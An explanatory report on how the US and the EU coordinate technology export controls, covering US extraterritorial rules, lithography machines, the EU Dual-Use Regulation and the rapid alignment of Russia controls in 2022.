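# EU–US coordination of technology export controls on Russia and on China

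## What is an export control, and how can American rules reach a European machine?

In February 2022, the United States and the European Union imposed closely matching controls on technology exports to Russia within days of each other. They have never adopted joint controls on exports to China of advanced chips or the machines that make them. The United States acted alone on those exports in October 2022, then dealt directly with the Netherlands, where the company that builds the most important machines is based.

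An export control is a rule that bars an item from leaving a territory, either entirely or without a government licence. The controls discussed here cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. Governments describe these items in a control list, usually by technical parameters. An exporter whose product fits a description applies for a licence, and officials then consider the buyer, the stated use and the chance that the goods will end up elsewhere.

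### Licences, catch-alls and sanctions

The licensing policy determines how sceptically officials treat an application. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can show why the sale deserves an exception. Under a policy of denial, they refuse every application outside the narrow exceptions the government has written down. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use controls. Under BIS's *Control Policy*, officials reviewing sales of chemicals that could go into weapons ordinarily decide case by case whether a sale would make a material contribution to a weapons programme. If the same chemicals are bound for Russia or Belarus, officials apply a policy of denial, with exceptions for a few activities such as civil space cooperation.

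The people who run the system treat the difference between the two harsher policies as real, though it can look small. Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told an industry audience that BIS already presumed denial for most sensitive goods going to Russia, because Russia had used chemical weapons against its own nationals. After the invasion of Ukraine, BIS moved to a policy of denial, which Kendler called "even more restrictive".

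Lists lag behind technology, so governments also keep catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods based on who will use them or for what purpose. An ordinary pump needs no licence until the exporter learns that it is going to a missile plant. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces the American catch-alls to the administration of George H. W. Bush, when the main worry shifted from the Soviet bloc to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

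Sanctions are formally a different instrument from export controls. *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann 2024) describes export controls as usually unlimited in time, applicable to all recipients and tied to general aims, whereas sanctions name a target and try to change its behaviour. Sanctions can also include measures unrelated to goods, such as asset freezes and travel bans. The distinction is weakest for Russia and China. The controls on Russia are largely sanctions that export licensing offices carry out, and the paper finds American controls on China "increasingly indistinguishable from sanctions measures". The legal label still matters in the EU, because sanctions there need the unanimous agreement of the member states and ordinary dual-use controls do not.

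### The four regimes

Most entries on a Western control list come from one of four international groups, known as the multilateral export control regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and related technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons and their ingredients. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and other dual-use goods, including chips and chipmaking equipment. None of the four is based on a treaty. Their coordination is informal and not legally binding, according to a 2023 Congressional Research Service report.

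Every participating state must agree before Wassenaar adds an item to its control list, so Russia, as a participant, can block any addition. An agreed item has legal force in a country only once that country's government writes it into national law, and each government decides for itself which licences to grant. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, which dissolved in 1994, was stricter. Its members were the United States and its allies, and they could block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc, a power Wassenaar members lack.

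The United States and the EU both draw on these lists, but the EU relies on them more. According to BIS's *National security*, the goods that the United States controls for national security reasons are generally those on the Wassenaar lists. The United States is also willing to add items on its own when the regimes cannot agree. Bromley and Brockmann point out that the EU's common list comes exclusively from the regimes. This difference mattered little while the regimes kept up with technology.

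Governments coordinate export controls because, if one supplier country refuses a sale and another makes it, the buyer still gets the goods, perhaps at a higher price, and the first country's companies lose the business. Where the regimes fail, like-minded countries can still act together outside them. *Kevin Wolf Testimony* calls such controls "plurilateral". The controls on Russia are of this type, as are the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines.

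### The American system

Congress has the constitutional power to regulate US foreign commerce, and it delegates the control of exports to the president. It let the statute delegating that power lapse for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls running. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ended this reliance on emergency powers by giving the president authority over dual-use exports with no expiry date.

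BIS writes and administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps the American control list, the Commerce Control List. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any licence application, and a disagreement can go through three interagency committees to the president. The United States is still one national government with one list, and it can change its rules in a single publication, whereas in the EU the common list is EU law and national authorities grant the licences.

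BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other organisations that it regards as a national security or foreign policy concern. Exports to a listed organisation require a licence, often even for goods that would not otherwise need one. Because the list applies export controls to named organisations, it is one reason why the textbook distinction between controls and sanctions is hard to maintain in American practice.

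US export controls affect European manufacturers because they apply beyond the US border. American-made goods stay under US jurisdiction wherever they go, and two rules extend that jurisdiction to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, jurisdiction depends on how much controlled American content a foreign product contains. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), it depends on whether specified American technology, software or tools were used to make the product. The European product the two governments have argued about most is the lithography machine.

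### What a lithography machine does

Chipmakers build a chip in layers and print the pattern of each layer with light. A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer images mean smaller transistors, and more of them on each chip. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

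where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor for the quality of the process, about 0.3 in good practice.

The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture reaches about 0.93, and the formula gives lines of about 62 nanometres. An immersion machine fills that gap with water, which bends light more strongly than air. This raises the aperture to 1.35 and shrinks the lines to about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print lines of about 12 nanometres, even with a modest aperture of 0.33. They are much harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

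A chipmaker without EUV can get below the 43-nanometre limit by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Because of this workaround, a ban on EUV sales alone did not satisfy Washington, and the dispute moved on to immersion DUV.

ASML, a company in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, where its only established competitor is Nikon of Japan. If the American government wants to keep these machines out of China, it therefore needs ASML to comply. It has some leverage over the company because ASML's machines are partly American. ASML owns Cymer, which makes light sources in San Diego.

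The machines also need constant maintenance. Light sources wear out, optics degrade, the moving stage that carries the wafer drifts out of alignment, and software needs updating. ASML's own engineers do much of this work in customers' plants, using spare parts that are hard to get elsewhere. So a control on parts and servicing can reduce the output of machines that a Chinese factory bought years ago, which a ban on new sales cannot do.

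### A hypothetical machine

Suppose a Dutch company builds a lithography machine containing 9 million euros' worth of controlled US parts and sells it to a chip plant in China for 60 million euros.

The ordinary de minimis threshold in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* is 25% of the value of the product. It drops to 10% for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. Only some American parts count towards it. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, controlled content means US-origin items that would themselves need a licence, or a formal licence exception, to go to the final destination. An American cable that anyone may ship to China adds nothing to the total, and the seller has to redo the sum for each country. The formula that BIS prescribes divides the controlled US content by the value of the finished item:

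9 million ÷ 60 million × 100 = 15%

At 15%, the machine is outside US jurisdiction on this test. The company could raise the controlled American content to 15 million euros, because a product at exactly 25% is still exempt. The same machine would come under US rules if it were bound for Iran.

For some goods, BIS has removed the threshold altogether. One such rule covers certain lithography machines for use in making advanced chips. If the hypothetical machine is of that type, even a fraction of 1% American content can bring it under the rule, so 15% is more than enough. An exception applies if the country from which the machine first ships has put that machine on its own control list. A footnote in the regulations records that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, and since then the exception has covered machines of this type that ship from the Netherlands. A government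 can therefore exempt its manufacturers from this American rule by adopting a control of its own.

Under the FDPR the 9 million euros may not matter. In Kendler's simplified account, if a production line outside the United States uses certain American tooling, its output is subject to US regulations. As of August 2026 the regulations had eleven groups of such rules, on subjects including Iran, supercomputers and the weights of AI models. Each one specifies the product, its connection to American technology, and its destination or user. One group applies to Russia and Belarus, with an exclusion for partner countries that run similar controls.

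For chipmaking equipment the important rule dates from December 2024, when BIS published a new set of controls in the Federal Register (2024). It covers specified machines on their way to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Dutch machine could fall under it in any of these ways:

- The company designed or made it directly from specified US technology or software.
- It came out of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.
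- It contains something that came out of such a plant, and a single chip is enough.

The last condition is very broad. A lithography machine is full of electronics, and few chip factories do without American tools. Even if the company replaced all 9 million euros of US parts with European ones, a Taiwanese chip on a German circuit board could still bring the whole machine under US jurisdiction. Not every FDPR works this way. In guidance on the version for Entity List companies, BIS told exporters that a part subject to US rules does not necessarily make the larger product subject to them, and that they must assess that product separately.

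A machine can be "subject to" the American regulations and still need no American licence, as is currently the case for many Dutch machines. The *Regional stability* section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, exempts shipments by companies in certain partner countries from the licence requirement attached to the chip-equipment FDPR, unless the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed state. The list that BIS published in December 2024 has 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An unlisted country can still qualify if it controls the same items and reviews licences in the same way.

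The exemption is very valuable to ASML, but it is part of an American regulation, and the US government can remove it without the Dutch government's agreement. Where an export needs both a Dutch and an American licence, the Dutch one is not enough, because the US rules state expressly that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with them.

European governments and companies have disliked this reach for decades. Bromley and Brockmann describe firms that cut the American components in their military and security equipment to avoid it. This makes sense as a way to stay under a 25% threshold, but it does little to avoid the FDPR.

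### The Trade and Technology Council

In 2021 the US and the EU launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum where their officials could discuss such complaints. One of its ten working groups covered export controls. That group's job was to exchange information on risks, licensing and enforcement, consult on coming rules and encourage similar approaches to sensitive technology. It could not adopt controls or grant licences. When it consulted industry in October 2021, companies complained that the reach of US controls into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. The complaint was still under discussion the following July, when Spain presented options for easing the rules on re-exports, according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2022). By then the officials in charge were crediting the TTC with the speed at which the two sides had coordinated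 their restrictions on Russia.

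## Who in the EU decides whether an export may leave?

The EU's 27 member states license exports under a common EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes that law, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, adopt it. The Commission also runs talks such as the TTC for the EU, but it cannot license exports.

The split follows from two rules in the EU treaties. Trade policy is an exclusive power of the EU, so a member state may legislate on it only with the EU's permission, but national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Export controls restrict trade for the sake of security, and for years it was unclear which rule governed them.

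### The furnace for Libya

The EU's first regulation on dual-use exports (European Union 1994) was based on the treaty article on trade, but member governments paired it with a foreign policy decision and described the two together as "an integrated system".

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took up the question the following year in the leading case, *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). Werner, a German company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982. It later received a Libyan order for a vacuum furnace, and in 1991 it applied for an export licence, which German officials refused. In September 1991 the German government added such furnaces to its national control list, for Libya only, because it feared that Libya would use them to develop missiles.

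Werner sued. The Frankfurt court that heard the case suspected that officials had worried more about Germany's reputation than about public security, and it asked the Court of Justice whether EU trade law allowed the refusal. The answer depended largely on how the judges classified the German rule, because Germany could act without the EU's permission only if a measure with foreign policy aims fell outside trade policy.

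The judges assessed Germany's rule by its effect. They held that a measure that prevents or restricts exports belongs to trade policy even if its purpose is security, because otherwise each government could decide for itself how far the common policy reached. National controls are therefore lawful only where EU law specifically authorises them. In *Leifer*, a criminal case decided on the same day, the court applied the same reasoning to the goods themselves, holding that a product with a military use still falls under trade policy.

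The court placed the power over exports with the EU but left most of the discretion to member states. An EU regulation of 1969 already let them restrict exports on grounds of public security. The judges read "public security" to include external security, and accepted that a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations could threaten its security. So EU law did not rule out a licence requirement like the German one, although the Frankfurt court still had to apply the test to the facts.

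Since 1995, a government defending an export control has had to point to a provision of EU law that permits the measure, rather than simply say that its security is its own affair. But these provisions give governments wide latitude, and the EU has kept them that way.

### What every member state must control

The main rules are now in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation. Its legal basis is the treaty article on trade policy, and it applies directly in every member state. The one firm common obligation, in Article 3, is that an exporter needs a licence for anything in Annex I, the EU's common control list, which has more than 1,800 entries.

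The exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and the licence is then valid for exports from anywhere in the EU. The authority must consider the country's international commitments, any sanctions in force, the intended use, the risk of diversion, and "national foreign and security policy". Because that policy differs between member states, two of them can lawfully reach opposite decisions when applying the same list entry to the same Chinese buyer.

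Other governments have only limited ways to intervene:

- If the goods are in another member state when the exporter applies, that state has ten working days to object, and its objection is binding.
- If a government believes that a sale might harm its own essential security interests, it can ask the licensing state to refuse. The two must then consult, but the licensing state may go ahead.
- If another member state has already refused an essentially identical sale, the authority must consult that state. It can still approve the sale, provided that it explains itself to the other states and the Commission.

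The Commission has no vote on any of this. Enforcement is national too, and each member state sets its own penalties.

Member states rarely refuse exports. In 2024 they authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion and refused 487 exports worth €0.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). China was the largest destination for individual licences, with €9.6 billion, or 36% of their value. The low refusal rate is weak evidence of leniency, since companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. National authorities also recorded 270 infringements in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, and imposed 144 penalties.

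### What each member state may add

Goods outside Annex I normally leave the EU without a licence. Article 4, the EU's catch-all control, makes an exception for three uses: weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods already exported illegally. The exporter needs a licence if the authority tells it that the goods are or may be for such a use. An exporter that already knows this must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

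All of that is compulsory, but Article 4 also allows a member state to pass a law requiring a licence whenever the exporter has grounds for suspecting one of the three uses, even if no official has contacted it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 member states had done so by May 2026, and Belgium had done so in part. Four years earlier, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) listed seven, again with Belgium in part. The Netherlands no longer reports such a law, and Germany and France did not have one in either year.

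Even the stricter version of Article 4 does little to restrict exports of new chipmaking tools, because a tool bound for a commercial factory in China falls under none of the three uses unless someone can connect the factory to weapons.

Article 9 is broader, and lets a member state ban the export of unlisted dual-use goods, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their approval. If the government has drawn up a national control list, the Commission publishes it in all the EU's official languages.

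In the 2026 notice, 19 of the 27 member states reported measures under Article 9, but only nine of them had controls on goods. The other ten reported a power to impose such controls, which gives customs officers little to enforce until a minister uses it. Belgium, Greece, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia reported no measures.

The nine sets of controls have little in common. Germany's covers certain etching machines for chipmaking, quantum computers and, if the destination is North Korea, ordinary all-wheel-drive trucks. Italy's covers aircraft piston engines and their parts when they are bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Lithuania prohibits a long list of goods, including ball bearings, smartphones and chipmaking machines, from leaving through its road crossings with non-EU countries. The Netherlands controls advanced chipmaking equipment, and France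 controls equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components.

German officials can also stop a single transaction under a separate law to protect Germany's essential security interests, its foreign relations or the peaceful coexistence of nations. They refused Werner its licence on much the same grounds.

Article 10 lets one member state require a licence for an item on another member state's national list. Suppose an Austrian company makes an etching machine that is on the German list. Austria has notified no list of its own, so the company can normally export the machine without a licence. It needs one if the Commission has published the German list and Austrian officials have told the company that the machine is or may be for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. The officials then decide whether to grant the licence, and they must inform the Commission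 and the other member states if they refuse.

Under Article 10 a licence "shall be required", but only once the Austrian officials contact the company, and nothing obliges them to do so. In practice, a member state can choose case by case whether to apply another's control. People outside the governments cannot easily tell how often this happens, because the annual notice does not cover Article 10.

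Goods also move freely inside the EU, so a German company could in principle send its etching machine to Austria and export it from there. Article 11 lets a member state close this gap by requiring a licence for the internal journey. The requirement applies if the exporter or the authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU, and if nobody will process the goods on the way. Thirteen member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, reported using this option in 2026. Belgium reported using it in part, and France, Italy and Spain did not report using it.

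### The sanctions route

The EU can also stop the same goods through a separate procedure that starts in foreign policy instead of trade policy. Under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council adopts a decision that sets the EU's position towards a country or a group of people. Any member state or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, can propose one. The vote must be unanimous, but a government that dislikes the measure can abstain without blocking it.

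That decision commits the governments but does not bind companies, so for trade restrictions the Council also adopts a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on a joint proposal from the High Representative and the Commission. The regulation needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. This vote is rarely difficult, since the same governments have just agreed on the substance. The Parliament has no vote and is only informed. Once in force, the regulation binds every company in the EU without any action by national parliaments.

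The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) points out that the EU's sanctions regulation on Russia uses the rules and procedures of the Dual-Use Regulation, so the national officials who handle ordinary licences also handle the exceptions that the sanctions permit.

The EU can impose sanctions very quickly if no member state vetoes them. Amending the Dual-Use Regulation takes longer because it requires legislation, but no single member state can block it.

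### Four routes for one new machine

Suppose a member state's government learns that a company on its territory has developed a new kind of etching machine that could help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The machine is not on any control list. The government wants exporters throughout the EU to need a licence for such machines, and it can try to achieve this in four ways.

| Route | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block it | Likely time |
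|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, then Annex I | Any participating state | All participating states, then the Commission | Any participating state, including Russia; later, the Parliament or the Council | About a year or more after Wassenaar agrees |
| Ordinary EU legislation | The Commission | The Parliament and the Council together | A majority in the Parliament, or a blocking minority in the Council | Probably more than a year |
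| National list | The government itself | The government itself | Nobody at EU level | Months |
| Sanctions | A member state or the High Representative | All 27 governments in the Council | Any member state | Days, if all agree |

Items usually reach Annex I through the regimes. The government would propose a technical description of the machine at Wassenaar, where every participant would have to accept it. Cyprus, the only EU member outside Wassenaar, would have no say at this stage, although the control would also bind Cypriot exporters. If they all agreed, the Commission would copy the entry into Annex I by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months.

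Updating Annex I, the EU's control list, takes time even when nobody objects. The export control regimes took decisions in 2023, the Commission adopted the matching update in September 2024, and it entered into force that November. Since 2022 the bigger obstacle has been Russia's veto in the regimes. In 2025 the Commission added items to Annex I without full agreement in the regimes, but only after every member state had accepted further commitments to control them (European Commission, 2025).

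Ordinary legislation avoids the Russian veto. The government cannot introduce a bill itself, so it would first have to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment to Annex I. The Parliament and the Council would then both have to pass it. The Council needs only a qualified majority, so one member state could not block the bill, but four or more that together have over 35% of the EU's population could.

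The current Dual-Use Regulation took about five years to become law. The Commission proposed it in 2016, and according to European Sources Online, an informal deal followed in November 2020 and the regulation entered into force in September 2021. Adding a few list entries may not take as long, since that bill rewrote the entire law and involved a long argument over surveillance technology. But even a short bill has to go through the same institutions, and a year would be quick.

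A government needs nobody's consent to adopt a national list. The Dutch minister responsible for trade told parliament in March 2023 that new controls on chipmaking equipment were coming, and the Netherlands adopted them in June. That October, the Commission published its first compilation of national lists, which allowed other member states to use those lists under Article 10.

The control would then apply in one of the 27 member states, and extending it to the rest would take 26 more national decisions. If the company is the only European maker of the machine, one country may be enough. If a competitor in another member state can build something similar, that state has to adopt its own list or contact the competitor under Article 10, and the first government cannot compel it to do either.

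Sanctions would cover the whole EU, but only for exports to the target. The government would have to ask the other 26 member states to name China, and probably to defend the decision to Beijing afterwards. A control list entry is diplomatically easier because it describes a machine and mentions no country, even when everyone knows which buyers it is meant to stop. Sanctions also usually have an expiry date, so the government would need unanimity again for each renewal.

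The Council route is the fastest in Europe when all the governments agree. The Council expanded its bans on dual-use exports to Russia immediately after the invasion of February 2022. It could act quickly partly because the EU had restricted some of these exports since July 2014, so the Council could amend an existing regulation.

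## How did the US and the EU align their Russia controls within days in 2022?

BIS imposed new controls on Russia on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and the Council adopted the EU's version the next day. The EU text fills 140 pages of the Official Journal, and parts of it match American rules down to the lettering of the paragraphs. Officials had evidently agreed on most of the content before the war began.

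### From Pittsburgh to the invasion

The TTC first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. In an annex to the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides agreed that export controls work best when many countries adopt them. They also recognised the importance of consulting each other, "where appropriate and feasible", before either introduced controls outside the multilateral regimes. The TTC's new working group was to build on an existing US–EU dialogue on export controls.

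The annex does not mention Russia, but it includes a complaint about "civil-military fusion policies", a phrase Western governments usually use for China's efforts to pass civilian technology to its armed forces. If the drafters had one country in mind, it was probably China.

The working group's first tasks were to meet, choose some topics, and hold an online event for industry, which took place on 27 October. BIS then invited written comments and received 30, totaling more than 300 pages. When Kendler discussed them in March 2022, her summary was still based on a "first review".

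Planning for a Russian invasion went through a different channel. In December 2021 Daleep Singh, an economic adviser on the White House's National Security Council, began discussing sanctions with Björn Seibert, who ran the office of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to a Wall Street Journal article copied on a CigarBid forum, *Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions*, the two men concentrated on Russia's state-owned banks and on export controls. One difficulty was that any given measure could hurt the United States and each of the 27 EU economies differently. The left-wing World Socialist Web Site (2022) lists Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, among the senior Treasury officials involved.

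Kendler's staff did the detailed work on export controls. Before the invasion, she and some Treasury colleagues travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, spent the following week in Brussels and brought the two sides to what Kendler called "final common ground". The stops in Paris and Berlin made sense because any member state can veto EU sanctions, so an agreement with the Commission alone would not have been enough. The Americans also held remote talks with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

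The formal steps then took three days. The European Commission's twelve *Annexes to the Joint Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2022) are dated 24 February, the day of the invasion. The Council adopted the regulation on 25 February, and it entered into force on 26 February. The US rule took effect on 24 February, although the Federal Register did not publish it until 3 March.

### Four American measures and their European counterparts

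Kendler described the American design in four parts. The EU wrote its own version of three of them and did not need the fourth.

One part covered goods that the four multilateral regimes already listed. For these, BIS tightened its presumption of denial to a policy of denial. The EU's change was bigger. Since 2014 it had banned exports of Annex I goods to Russia only if they were for military use or a military user. Article 2 of *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) banned their export to anyone in Russia.

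The US and the EU also made similar exceptions, covering humanitarian needs, maritime safety, civil telecommunications, cooperation in space and the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies. The EU was more lenient towards existing business, because a company could apply before 1 May for permission to complete a contract signed before 26 February. BIS offered no such option.

BIS also moved 45 military end users, the organisations that supply or make up Russia's armed forces, from a narrower list to the Entity List. They included the defence ministry, the aircraft maker Sukhoi and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. BIS added two more organisations, which work on quantum technology. Suppliers now needed a licence to send them almost anything subject to American rules except food and medicine, and BIS's policy was to refuse.

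All 47 names also appear in Annex IV of the EU regulation, mostly in the same order. Both lists give the aircraft maker Irkut three entries under slightly different names. In one place the EU list joins two organisations with a semicolon, which is how BIS separates names in its own text, so it looks as if someone pasted them from there. Copying them would not have required secret cooperation, since BIS had published 43 of the names in December 2020.

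The EU list is longer than the American additions and includes the gunmaker Kalashnikov, several shipyards and the tank builder Uralvagonzavod. But its effect is narrower, because its restrictions apply only to goods on two EU control lists, while BIS restricted nearly everything within its jurisdiction. Other partners treated these organisations differently, some with financial sanctions instead of export controls.

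The most demanding measure for the EU covered less advanced goods, which the United States controls on its own as "anti-terrorism" items. BIS had generally let exporters send these to Russia without a licence. It now extended the policy of denial to 52 of these entries on its control list. It reasoned that Russia needed these parts for its aircraft, ships and electronics but could not make many of them itself.

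Annex I, which follows the regimes, had no equivalent entries, so the Council added a new list, Annex VII, to its 2014 sanctions regulation (Regulation 833/2014). Article 2a bans the sale of goods on that list to buyers in Russia or for use there, with much the same exceptions as for Annex I.

Annex VII, which EU officials call the "Advanced Technology List", includes some items that are not advanced. It covers any microprocessor with a clock speed above 25 MHz, a speed that ordinary desktop computers passed in the early 1990s. It also covers oscilloscopes, large diesel engines for trucks, diving gear and life jackets.

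Much of the EU's list is recognisably American. The threshold for diesel engines is 298 kilowatts, an odd number in metric units but equal to 400 horsepower. The entry for mass-market encryption products has paragraphs (a) and (b) marked "Not used" and lists the goods in paragraph (c), as the American list does. The EU had adopted controls that the United States designed alone and that no multilateral regime had approved.

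The fourth part was the foreign direct product rule. BIS had used such rules before, but Kendler said it had never extended one to an entire country. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), there are two new versions:

- The Russia FDPR covers a foreign-made item that comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant that depends on it, if the seller knows that the item is going to Russia, or into a part or machine that is. Ordinary goods outside the American control list are exempt.
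- The military version applies to sales involving the 47 newly listed organisations and two Russian intelligence services. It reaches a wider range of goods, including many that are not on the control list, and BIS refuses every application.

BIS expected the country-wide version to generate about 2,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with 350 for the new requirement on goods already within its jurisdiction. Most of the new applications would therefore be for goods made outside the United States.

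The EU created a category of "partner country" for countries with substantially equivalent controls, and in February 2022 it listed only the United States. National authorities in the EU could license some civilian exports to Russian firms owned by companies from a partner country, and the Commission could exchange information with that country's government. The EU did not write an equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR).

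The Council also went further than Kendler's four parts. It banned exports of oil refining equipment and of all aircraft, spacecraft and their parts. It also forbade European companies to insure or maintain such aircraft for Russian customers.

### The exclusion for partners

Without an exception, the Russia FDPR would have required companies across Europe to apply for US licences just as their own governments were banning the same exports. BIS avoided this with the Russia Exclusions List. Companies shipping from a listed country that has committed to substantially similar controls do not need a US licence under either of the new FDPRs.

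The first list had 32 countries: the 27 EU member states, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BIS included some countries that had promised controls but not yet adopted them. The EU was in this position on 24 February, since its regulation entered into force two days later.

Countries on the list also get a concession on the de minimis rule. American parts that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons do not count as controlled content in foreign products shipped from these countries to Russia. Parts on the regimes' control lists generally still count. The concession does not cover American-made goods, so a European distributor still needs permission from BIS to send an American oscilloscope to Russia.

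Suppose an Austrian company makes 100 MHz microcontrollers, the small processors that run industrial machinery, in a factory that depends on American chipmaking tools. In April 2022 the company wants to send €500,000 worth of these microcontrollers to a Russian company that makes controls for lifts.

A year earlier, the exporter could normally have shipped the chips without a licence, because they are too ordinary for Annex I and the buyer has no connection to the military. Now they fall under Annex VII because they exceed its 25 MHz threshold. They also meet the conditions of the Russia FDPR because of the tools in the factory.

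If Austria were not on the exclusions list, the company would need a licence from BIS, whatever Austrian law said. Because Austria is on the list, it deals only with the Austrian authorities. For the lift company the outcome is the same, and the chips stay in Austria. But other buyers would fare differently:

| Russian buyer of the chips | BIS, if Austria were not excluded | Austrian authority, under the EU regulation |
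|---|---|---|
| Independent maker of lift controls | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same company, under a contract signed in January 2022 | Refuses | Can approve if the exporter applies before 1 May |
| Factory wholly owned by a French company, for civilian use | Decides case by case | Can approve |
| Rostec, a state-owned arms group | Refuses | Can approve only in an emergency or under an old contract |

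The exclusion helps European companies because an authority at home decides the difficult cases under its own law, and because they do not have to trace which American tools went into each product. It is not a way for them to keep selling to Russia. It also dealt with the complaint about American jurisdiction that companies had made at the TTC's October 2021 event. Kendler said that BIS had designed the exclusion with those comments in mind.

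The US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also gave other governments little reason to refuse to align. If a government adopted no controls, its manufacturers would still lose Russian sales of any listed product made with the relevant American technology, and a US agency would make the licensing decisions. If it adopted similar controls, its manufacturers would lose largely the same sales, but its own authorities would make those decisions. Aligning required a greater sacrifice for goods made without American technology, because the FDPR did not cover them.

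It is harder to say how much the exclusion influenced the EU. Seibert and Singh had been discussing export controls since December, and European governments had their own reasons to act against Russia. The exclusion more likely removed a grievance that could have delayed the agreement than secured European consent.

The pressure is easier to see on governments that had not yet decided whether to adopt the controls. In March 2022 Kendler said that BIS was discussing adoption with them and, where adoption was unlikely, helping them and their industries understand how the FDPR would work in their countries.

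### From 32 partners to a coalition of 39

By the time of Kendler's speech on 30 March, 33 countries had joined the United States. The group became known as the Global Export Control Coalition (GECC), and the European Commission counts 39 members, including the United States. The partners added since the first exclusions list are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan.

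Washington wanted so many partners because controls on American goods alone would have affected very little of what Russia bought. According to Kendler, about 5% of Russia's imports came from the United States, while the coalition as a whole supplied roughly 50%. The FDPR could extend American controls to some foreign goods, but BIS would then have had to police factories all over the world without help from local customs officers.

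These percentages cover all imports, most of which were not on any control list. In April 2022, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo gave a figure for advanced technology alone, saying that the allies' controls had cut off about half of Russia's imports of it. By either measure, about half of the market remained open to suppliers outside the coalition, such as China. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) has since found that direct EU exports of the goods Russia's military needs most have largely stopped, but that circumvention continues.

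### How much credit does the TTC deserve?

Officials on both sides credited the TTC. Marchal's *Valdis Dombrovskis in Washington DC* reports that Raimondo said its work on export controls had "laid the foundation for swift collaboration", and that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, agreed. Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador in Washington, called the alliance the two sides had built in the TTC "critical" to the Russia controls, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *EU ambassador*. All three had an interest in showing that the new forum worked.

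The European Parliamentary Research Service, which was less directly involved, took the same view on the grounds that experts from the two sides were already working together on these matters when Russia invaded. This is plausible, because BIS was responsible for the American side of the working group and also negotiated the Russia controls. It is easier to agree on the wording of a control list with people whose system you already understand.

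But the working group had produced little by then. *Key takeaways from the inaugural EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council meeting* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found "few tactical policy recommendations" in the Pittsburgh outcome. Five months later BIS was still reviewing industry's comments. Kendler herself said that the response to Russia had "jump-started the work of the TTC", which suggests that much of the influence ran from the Russia response to the TTC.

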